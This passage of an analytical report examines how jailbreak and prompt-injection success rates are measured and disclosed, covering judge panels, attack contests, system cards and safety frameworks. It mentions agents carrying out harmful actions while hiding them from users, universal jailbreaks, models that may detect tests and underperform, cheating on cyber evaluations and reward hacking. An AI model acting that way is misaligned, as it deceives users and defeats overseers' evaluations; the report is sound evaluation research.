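To avoid these failures, they recommend that researchers state exactly what they are measuring and make sure the quantities they compare would support the conclusion. Researchers should also check that answering the test requests would actually be harmful, report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak method, and correct for any large differences. Most such problems are hard to fix afterwards unless the team has kept detailed records of individual attempts.

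Comparisons between companies rarely come close to this standard. One row of VentureBeat's comparison puts 4.7% for Opus 4.5 beside 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The first is the ART score, the second comes from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before it was patched, and the third covers only requests for malicious code. VentureBeat acknowledges that some of the figures "are not measuring the same thing", but a reader who looks only at the table would think Anthropic's model was about 19 times safer than GPT-5. The companies' published tests still differed in spring 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four kinds of use and several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use and Google published no such results for its Gemini 3 models.

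### One team and one method

Attack success rates are much more useful when one team tracks one system and keeps the method fixed. This removes most of the possible differences between measurements and makes the judge's errors more likely to be similar in each. In its browser test, for example, Anthropic used the same attacker against Opus 4.5 and found success rates of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

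The drop to 1.4% is far too large to be chance, even if 1.4% is not the true rate for real attackers. The drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could easily be noise. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether attacks succeeded, and says it misses almost no successes but may count some failed attacks as successes. If so, the 1.4% may include failed attacks, and the new safeguards may be more effective than that figure implies.

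Chouldechova and colleagues allow for this kind of use, since the comparison can meet both of their conditions. They also exempt red-teaming done only to find examples of failure, not to measure anything.

Test methods are hard to keep fixed from one model to the next. Anthropic's test of Claude Code, its coding product, had 49 malicious requests in the Opus 4.5 system card and 61 by the Opus 5 card. Anthropic reruns older models on the current version of the test and warns that their scores may differ from those in earlier cards. Models are therefore better compared within one card than across several.

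Even a fixed test can stop measuring the same thing, for example if its requests appear in a model's training data. A new model may also write longer or vaguer answers than the old one, causing the same judge to make more mistakes.

### Astra's 91.5%

*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is comparing two of its own models, apparently on the same tests, so this is closer to Anthropic's browser comparison than to VentureBeat's table. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of requests or attempts, the judge, or a margin of error.

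The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 91.5% is a simple share of requests, there were at least 47 requests, because no smaller number gives that percentage. With 47 independent requests, a gap of more than 32 points would almost never arise by chance. The evidence would be weaker if the requests were variations on a handful of jailbreaks.

The source of the jailbreaks matters more. OpenAI tests its models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. If people found many of these by attacking Sol, then Sol is at a disadvantage, because those jailbreaks were selected for having worked on it. Astra might do worse on attacks developed against Astra.

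If every request that the model didn't refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol. If an attacker tries each request ten times, the share of requests that succeed at least once could be higher. For Astra, it could range from 8.5%, if the same requests succeed every time, to 59%, if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. For Sol, the range is 41% to over 99%. The ranges overlap, so these figures don't show how large Astra's advantage is against a persistent attacker, though it probably still has one.

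Refusals are also only one layer of protection. OpenAI says it mainly improved the classifiers around the model for GPT-5.6 and invested more in the model itself for Astra. A 59% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that 41% of these attacks would have succeeded against the product people used. Some answers that aren't refusals are also harmless, as the dating-app question shows.

A refusal rate for malicious requests should be read alongside one for harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. In the Claude Code test, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 5 (92% against 89%), but it also carried out fewer of the permitted ones (92% against almost all). OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, but doesn't report how often this happens alongside the 91.5%. OpenAI's claim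 is therefore reasonable evidence that it made Astra refuse cyber jailbreaks more often, but weak evidence about how much harder Astra is to misuse.

### Contest rates

The contests that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and others produce very large numbers of attempts. In the first contest, success rates for the 22 models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to VentureBeat. Across all models, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest, and about 3.2% of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded in the second.

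The two overall rates are close mostly by coincidence. In the first contest, an attack succeeded if it got the agent to break a rule. In the second, Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The second contest also covered only attacks hidden in outside material and tested a different group of models. The similar percentages therefore don't show that agents failed to improve between the contests.

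Both figures are per-attempt rates, so they include the failed attempts of contestants who were still working out what to do. A contestant who stops after breaking a model on the 50th attempt produces a rate of 2%, even though a determined attacker did break the model. A beginner who fails 500 times lowers the rate and makes the model look safer. With so many attempts, the ordinary margin of error is tiny, but it doesn't account for who the contestants were or when they stopped.

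Attack success rates depend heavily on whether failed attempts are included. ART reuses only the attacks that succeeded in the first contest, and its rates are far above the contest's single-digit rates.

Attack success rates from contests are more useful for ranking models than for judging how safe any one model is. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, provided similarly skilled people put about equal effort into attacking both models. For models whose rates differ by less than a percentage point, the ranking could depend on which contestants happened to attack which model.

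### Five judges and three Claude models

An Italian study shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. In its first version, from June 2026, three judges rechecked apparent successes against two Claude models. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of those it checked, so it contributed almost nothing to the decision. The revised version, Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, uses five judges from five companies and adds a third model.

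An automated attacker worked through 7,826 harmful goals. A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of five judges later reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. The panel rejected a large share of the flagged answers, including about 84% for one type of attack on Opus 4.8. The judges also differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

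Franco kept every verdict, which makes it possible to see what happens under other rules. These are the rates for the two types of attack that all three models faced:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

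Opus 4.8's attack success rate is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest, even though the answers are the same. Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the least robust when one judge is enough, but Fable 5.1 is the least robust when at least three must agree, so the order of those two depends on which rule the researcher chooses. Publishing the whole table is much better than picking one rule.

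The mix of attacks has a similar effect. A search that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% of the goals against Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts. Pooling all the attacks on that model gives a rate of 2.0%, mostly because the disguises supplied 70% of the attempts. Each disguised prompt counts as one attempt, but so does each whole search, in which the attacker can write and discard many prompts.

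Fable 5's good results are largely due to how often it returned no answer. It answered only 56% of the attacks in the table, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only the attacks that got an answer, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The original rates are better for measuring how often an attacker gets harmful material, since an unanswered attack produces none, while the adjusted rates are better for understanding why the models differ. For single-prompt attacks that relied on persuasion, the models still differed widely after the same adjustment, with success rates of 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

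The panel can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the scoring model missed, because it doesn't review them. No person has checked the verdicts on a large scale. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened by refusing, warning or explaining, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that read only the opening would have counted them as refusals, which is another reason to ask how OpenAI counted Astra's answers.

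The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a more serious problem, because the attacker changed as well as the model. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and, in the search attacks, a different scoring model too. With unanswered attacks left out, the study's figures for the two models under search still differed, at 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco says this gap disappeared, and gives that as one reason a stronger attacker can't explain the whole difference between the models. The much larger gap under persuasion is harder to explain by the attacker alone, so Fable 5.1 may well be less robust to persuasion. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hadn't done this when the revised study came out.

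## What developers publish about their programmes

Developers keep detailed records of their red-teaming campaigns but publish only what they choose to include in a system card or post. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's accounts shifted from describing the testers to mostly reporting scores.

### From headcounts to scores

The external red-teaming section of GPT-4o's system card opens with the numbers of testers, languages and countries. OpenAI says it asked the testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards as engineers improved them. The section does not report how many attacks the testers tried or how many worked.

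The card mostly does not break down its results by the 45 languages. OpenAI gives the classifier for unapproved voices one score for English and another for all other languages combined, which could hide a bad result in one of them.

The introductions to OpenAI's later cards don't give languages or countries. In the introduction to GPT-5.5's card, from April 2026, OpenAI mentions targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology but doesn't say how many testers took part. The only headcount there is for the "nearly 200 early-access partners", who gave feedback on real uses of the model rather than red-teaming it.

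For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that experts and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That is roughly 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run these models, working for 29 days. Like a headcount of testers, this figure measures effort, not coverage. If the program wrote all its attacks in English, running it for longer would not test the safeguards in Yoruba.

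OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that the model is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the number of testers, languages or countries. The overview is a seven-point summary, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much more, including a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. The table compares OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's red-teaming with the Astra overview and the card's passage on Gray Swan.

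| Item | GPT-4o red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra overview | Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | More than 100 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Languages | 45 spoken by testers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Countries | 29 in testers' backgrounds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fields | 26, self-reported | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
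| Model version | Early checkpoints to final candidates | Not stated | A checkpoint with safeguards on |
| Access | Internal tool, then iPhone app | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scope | A list of harms, from fraud to copyright | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions in coding, tool use and computer use |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Successes | Examples, no total | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
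| Severity | Not stated | Not stated | Types of harm, no ratings |
| Fixes and retests | Safeguards improved between phases | Fixes, and retests on old jailbreaks | Not stated |
| Author of the account | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI withheld | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The overview omits 11 of the 14 items, and the account of GPT-4o omits four. The Gray Swan passage includes the number of attacks and a success rate, which the GPT-4o account lacks, but has no information about the people who wrote the attacks. The attacks came from contests held in early 2026, so presumably many people contributed. If nearly all of them wrote in English, the 8.5% success rate mainly reflects attacks in English.

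These items are most useful when they describe the same campaign, because readers cannot relate the effort to the result if the headcount comes from one exercise and the success rate from another. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5 biology campaign is better than all three columns in this respect. It covers the number of testers, their qualifications, access and hours, the jailbreaks they reported, and how many of those were serious.

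Later cards explain the design of the tests better. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that automated attackers wrote its fixed set of jailbreaks to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals for these results, but it left them out when it announced Astra's 91.5% refusal rate.

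It can be hard to tell which model a result describes. OpenAI mostly applies GPT-5.5's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more computing power per answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but readers have to check whether a given test covered Pro.

Cards also change after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because the test had been misconfigured, removed a chart it thought was confusing, and added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability. It recorded these changes in a dated log, so anyone quoting the card should give the date of the version they used.

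The system cards now report external testing in several different chapters. The Astra card includes UK AISI's findings in its chapters on alignment and monitorability (how well people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning), and Apollo Research's in the alignment chapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is also organised by type of risk. This helps readers look up a particular risk, such as biological weapons, but anyone who wants to know how much testing outsiders did has to check several chapters.

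### Comparing one company with another

Companies choose their own tests, and even results from the same testing firm can differ between cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for Astra both report results for GPT-5.6 Sol against Gray Swan's attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate against Sol is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic's test had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, and the settings may have differed too.

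The 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card therefore can't be fairly compared directly with the 8.5% for Astra in OpenAI's. Sol's results on the two tests allow a rough adjustment. If OpenAI's test was harder for Astra in the same proportion as for Sol, Astra would have scored about 6.3% on Anthropic's version, still about three times the rate for Opus 5. But this adjustment is little better than a guess, because the extra attacks may have worked better against one OpenAI model than the other.

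Sometimes there is nothing to compare, as with the prompt-injection results that VentureBeat found missing for Google's Gemini 3 models.

An outside organisation can avoid this problem by giving every model the same test. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety results with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models (Gray Swan, 2026). In its test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

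Public results also let readers check a company's claims. Gray Swan's press release says five named models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking (cheating to complete a task), between 0.7% and 9.5%. The tracker lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, so at least one of the five had a higher rate than Neon. Gray Swan may have written the claim before it tested Neon.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It contrasts them with the private evaluations it does for AI companies, which suggests that those customers have some say over what the public learns from the private work. Gray Swan earns money from companies it rates, so readers have reason to look at the policy as well as the scores. Readers can't learn from the tracker what a developer's own outside testers did before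 release.

### When testers write the account

A tester's own report can include information that a success rate can't convey, such as when each step of the testing took place. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November, which would be enough time for a small fix but probably not for retraining the model.

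SecureBio also describes the versions it tested, which all used the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One had the outer biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full safeguards that customers would get.

The most important finding came from SecureBio's tests of an early version with the classifiers off. This version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, presumably the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests even without the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along.

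This account is short and doesn't reveal any attack, but it shows that one layer was weak and that another would have stopped these requests. Testers would have missed the weakness if they had tested only the finished product, and a report on the early version alone would have made the product look less safe than it was. The retest used the same task, so it doesn't show that the updated version would refuse other dangerous requests.

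Developers can also publish outside results that disagree with their own. According to Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's tests found very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Zvi suspects that the model detected it was being tested and performed below its ability. The tests may also have measured different things, but OpenAI deserves credit for including a result that made its model look more dangerous.

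OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. It adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, which Zvi says partly mitigated the problem.

### Which reasons for silence hold up

The best reason for withholding information is that it could help an attacker. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that attackers might use. Company leaders relied on the internal report when they decided the safeguards were good enough for release, so the public sees their conclusion but only part of the evidence for it.

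OpenAI also withholds details that could do real harm if published. It has not published three detailed scenarios for biological attacks, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, although it showed them to selected outsiders. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system, OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and methods because some systems might still be unpatched.

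Most items in the table are much less sensitive. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that 12 people spent 300 hours testing a model in Yoruba, or that they used a chat window. Even results from a dangerous field can be safe to publish. Irregular tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest. These figures show how capable the models are without describing how they exploited any flaw.

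Success rates by language are a harder case. If a developer reports that attacks succeed 1% of the time in English and 6% in Yoruba, it has told attackers which language to try. They could find this out with free translation software, but the report would save them time. The developer could wait to publish the rates until it has fixed and retested the weakness. If it can't fix it, it could still publish how many attempts it made in Yoruba and give the success rate to a regulator or a few trusted reviewers.

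Trade secrets explain less of what developers leave out. A rival might learn something from a classifier's design or training data, but a report on outside testing doesn't need to include either. Publishing the total hours of testing would give a rough idea of the budget, which seems a minor disclosure. The testers' fields might reveal an unannounced product, for example if a company suddenly recruited 30 audio specialists, but a system card comes out with the product, so by then there is usually no secret left.

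Contracts, such as the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, explain well why testers stay silent but not why the developer does, since the developer asked for the secrecy and could usually waive it. A testing firm may have methods to protect, and a government institute may have classified information, but neither should prevent a developer from publishing the number of testers or the dates of a campaign.

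Some details could also identify a tester. If a campaign had only one Yoruba-speaking banker, a colleague might recognise her from her language and profession together. The developer could combine small groups or describe her experience more broadly. Test questions also need protection, because later scores would be meaningless if the questions ended up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason.

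Companies may also withhold results because a developer that reports 46 jailbreaks seems to have a less safe model than a competitor that reports none, even if the competitor hardly looked for any. This commercial worry is reasonable, but it would be smaller if every company had to fill in the same form.

### What safety frameworks promise

A system card describes tests a developer has already done. A safety framework is a developer's policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks, so it could commit the developer to outside testing in advance. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

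In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 companies' frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

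The assessment treats open-ended red-teaming as a way to identify unknown risks. Unlike testers on a biological weapons campaign, who know what they are looking for, open-ended testers might find something like GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for such risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and didn't define a process for detecting other threats. A useful process would probably specify who searches, how often they do it, and what the company does when they find something unexpected.

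A company with a low score on this point may still do open-ended testing. OpenAI asked GPT-4o's testers to explore and look for new risks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. But a company can quietly stop doing something it never promised to do. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a change log like the one in the Astra card, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or just weakens the commitment.

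Aviation and nuclear power may be an unfair standard, because both had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. For risk identification alone, it would score 47%, compared with a median of 16%. Companies could therefore raise their scores a lot by adopting practices that other companies already have.

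The same approach works for reports on outside testing. OpenAI has published the testers' languages and countries for GPT-4o, the hours of testing and severity of findings for GPT-5, and the number of attempts for Astra. SecureBio has published the dates, safeguard settings and a retest for GPT-6.2 Astra. No single account puts all these details together, but nearly every item in the earlier table has been published for at least one campaign, so it is hard to argue that disclosing them is impractical.

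### How the law uses these frameworks

Laws in the European Union and California now refer to safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic (very large-scale) risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain risk-management criteria.

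California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

For outside readers, the main difference is that the Californian law makes companies publish the framework, whereas the European duty is to supply it to a regulator. A company can show a regulator details that would be unsafe to publish, such as the success rate of attacks in a language where safeguards are still weak.

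California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. It would be much easier to show that a developer had broken a promise to have outsiders test every new model in ten named languages than a promise to "consider" outside testing "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like these for important actions, including pausing development. Since most frameworks barely commit developers to looking for unknown risks, the requirement gives the state little to enforce on open-ended red-teaming.

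A company could also meet a promise of outside testing with a single campaign in English. A reader who wants to know how a model was tested in Yoruba, for example, would need the framework to name the languages and places to be covered, and the system card to report the results for each.

### A model report entry

The entry below would let a reader judge the coverage of one campaign. The model, the campaign and all the numbers are invented.

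| Item | Invented entry for "Example Model 3" |
|---|---|
| Campaign and version | Financial fraud, 1–19 March; final release candidate, unchanged at release except for one classifier update |
| Testers | 24 outsiders, paid by the hour: 14 fraud specialists and 10 experienced jailbreakers |
| Languages and places | English and Yoruba for Nigeria, Indonesian for Indonesia; all the specialists had worked in the country within the past three years |
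| Hours | English 300, Indonesian 180, Yoruba 120 |
| Access and scope | Chat window, all safeguards on, account bans off; 20 locally written goals per language, any method; no voice or images |
| Attempts (whole conversations) | English 1,000, Indonesian 600, Yoruba 400, divided equally among the goals |
| Successes | English 10 (1%), Indonesian 12 (2%), Yoruba 24 (6%); at least one success on 4, 5 and 9 of the 20 goals |
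| Judges and severity | Two local specialists per language, who agreed on 90% of answers; 6 of the 46 successes rated severe, all in Yoruba |
| Fixes and retests | Classifier updated; 200 new attempts in Yoruba by different testers gave 4 successes (2%), none severe |
| Author and omissions | Written by the developer; testers checked it and could add objections; prompts and answers withheld because they could be reused |

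Testers spent an average of 18 minutes per conversation in each of the three languages, so longer conversations don't explain the higher success rate in Yoruba. Testers achieved more than twice as many goals in Yoruba as in English, even though they made 20 attempts at each Yoruba goal and 50 at each English one. With equal numbers of attempts, the gap would probably have been wider. The update seems to have helped, though the retest was smaller and used different people. The entry doesn't cover fraud in Hausa, another major Nigerian language, or scams that use a cloned voice.

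## What a programme's results can and cannot establish

If a tester gets a model to write a convincing scam letter, and a colleague repeats the attack and gets another, they have shown that the model can write such letters, however many times it refused before. But if 100 testers try and none succeeds, the 101st still might. Finding no successful attacks therefore supports a claim of safety only if several other things are also true.

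Even when testers reproduce a failure, they have shown little more than that it can happen in the version they attacked, with the access they had. They haven't shown how often it would happen or how much harm it would do.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI reported the results of UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards with several changes, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking them.

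UK AISI's test showed that experts could get past the earlier safeguards in less than a working day. It didn't show that the released safeguards had the same weakness, since OpenAI had changed them, or that the changes worked, since UK AISI never confirmed that they did. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test, so the claim may not cover UK AISI's jailbreak.

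Six hours may still be an improvement on older models. Computer Weekly reports that UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from one team, and another might have needed two hours or 20. Anyone who was given the finished method would need much less time.

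### The argument from a clean result

Suppose that UK AISI had found nothing in those six hours. To conclude that GPT-5.5 was safe from serious cyber misuse, OpenAI would have needed an argument like this:

1. The testers were able to cause a serious failure if the system was prone to one.
2. They searched where serious failures matter.
3. They would have recognised a serious failure.
4. The system they tested is the one OpenAI released.
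5. The model behaved in the tests as it would in use.
6. Therefore, serious failures are rare in use.

If any of the five premises is false, the clean result may be due to the test rather than the model. A developer that reports only "no successful attacks" leaves its readers to assume that all five are true.

### Able testers

Testers can miss weaknesses because they lack skill, time or access. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours of testing OpenAI's safeguards. With only five hours, they would presumably have reported none, even though the safeguards would have been just as weak.

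Testing time varies widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude models. Testers recruited from the general public or at live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release. If a tester finds no failures in 40 minutes, the failures ruled out are mostly those that are easy to find.

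A developer can answer this objection with a positive control, in which the same team attacks a model that definitely has the weakness. If the team breaks that model nine times out of ten, its failure to break the new one is informative. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

The configuration problem kept OpenAI from getting an unusually informative test, because the earlier configuration of GPT-5.5 could have served as a rough control. UK AISI's experts had just broken that configuration, which was similar to the final system, in six hours. If they had then spent two days on the final system and found nothing, that would have been good evidence that OpenAI's changes had worked.

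### The right places

A highly skilled team can still look in the wrong places, for example by testing only in English. Kaur shows mathematically that, without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

Testers tend to pick easy targets, especially when they have little time. Feffer and colleagues think that more complex risks may have gone untested in some exercises as a result. They also found an imbalance in research. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that Feffer and colleagues expected everyone to reject, such as leaks of private data. However, a count of papers doesn't show what developers test in private, and hate speech matters even if people disagree about its definition.

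No team can test everything, so it is best to limit claims to what was tested. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers name the important risks they knowingly left untested. A developer that tested fraud in English could then claim that fraud failures are rare in English. The evidence could support that claim, though it is weaker than calling the model safe. A coverage grid like the one described earlier would show the claim's limits.

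### Recognising a failure

A programme can report a clean result because its judges missed dangerous answers, and experts don't always agree on which answers are dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, in which experts differed considerably on how much AI adds to biological risk. Two panels could therefore read the same answers and report different numbers of failures.

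Planted answers (see the section on expertise) can show how much a panel misses. Developers can also define failure more broadly. Suppose a model gives complete, working instructions for one prompt in 10,000, but at least one useful step for one in 100. A few hundred prompts would probably reveal the second problem but not the first. If a model passes a test in which even one useful step counts as a failure, it has also passed the test for complete instructions.

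Kaur thinks an ordinary benchmark can detect a very rare harm only with this kind of sensitivity. But judges will also flag more harmless answers, and a useful model may always have some answers flagged. The developer then has to defend its decisions about borderline answers, which at least allows a more open discussion than a reported count of zero.

### The released system

The system that outsiders test can differ from the one the public gets, as GPT-5.5 shows. The difference can also grow after release because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, models and products often change while in use. A mistake like the one in UK AISI's test version could also switch off a safeguard in a released product that had passed every test.

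Developers can't stop all changes to a system while outsiders finish testing it, and many changes are too small to matter. As a compromise, developers could reasonably have outsiders test the final configuration, then publish a list of later changes and explain why each one doesn't affect the result. If a change affects the safeguard that stopped most of the attacks, the developer should repeat the test.

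### Behaviour in tests and in use

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 expressed at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one test that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform deliberately, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly, which would normally be reassuring. But it expressed this awareness in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform and in none of those that didn't, so it may have answered honestly because it had noticed the test.

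Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because a model that responds more cautiously whenever a prompt looks like a test will probably be as cautious on the 10,000th prompt as on the first. Models can also distort results by cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The objection that a model may be more cautious when tested is weaker for jailbreak tests. A real criminal's request for help with a cyberattack looks much like a tester's, so a model that becomes cautious with one will probably be cautious with the other. This reasoning doesn't apply to tests of a model's own misconduct, because ordinary use has no attacker's request to trigger that caution.

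Developers can also use material from real conversations. OpenAI took conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. From the results, it estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially break its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. Even at that low rate, a million turns would include about 560 potential violations. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. But the prompts come from ordinary use, so the model is presumably less likely to identify them as a test.

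### How much a clean result should change a belief

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion still depends on how many attempts the testers made. The zero-failure formula from the section on coverage gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. Kaur's July 2026 preprint also calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind.

Suppose a model is one of two kinds. The worse kind gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and the better kind to 0.05%. Testers send 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and get no harmful answers. The chance of this is 0.999^520, or 59%, for the worse model and 0.9995^520, or 77%, for the better one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the clean result:

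[(1 − worse rate) ÷ (1 − better rate)]^*n* = 0.77

Here *n* is the number of prompts. The new odds that the model is the worse kind are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who started with even odds (a 50% chance) would end with odds of 0.77 to 1 (a 44% chance). A ratio of 1 would change nothing, and 0.77 is close to 1, so 520 clean prompts are almost no evidence about which of the two models they have.

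The result is quite different when harm is more common. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the worse model has only a 25% chance of passing all 138 prompts, and the better model has a 50% chance. A clean result therefore halves the odds that the tested model is the worse one. The last column of the table assumes even odds before testing.

| Harm rates compared | Prompts, none harmful | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is the worse model |
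|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 520 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 915 | 0.01 | 1% |

When harm is ten times rarer, testers need about ten times as many prompts for the same change in belief. Kaur calls the largest change one result can produce within a given testing budget the "evidential ceiling". With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the worse model's harm rate is above about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know whether help with weapons is rarer than that. If it is, developers need other kinds of evidence, because a larger benchmark won't solve the problem.

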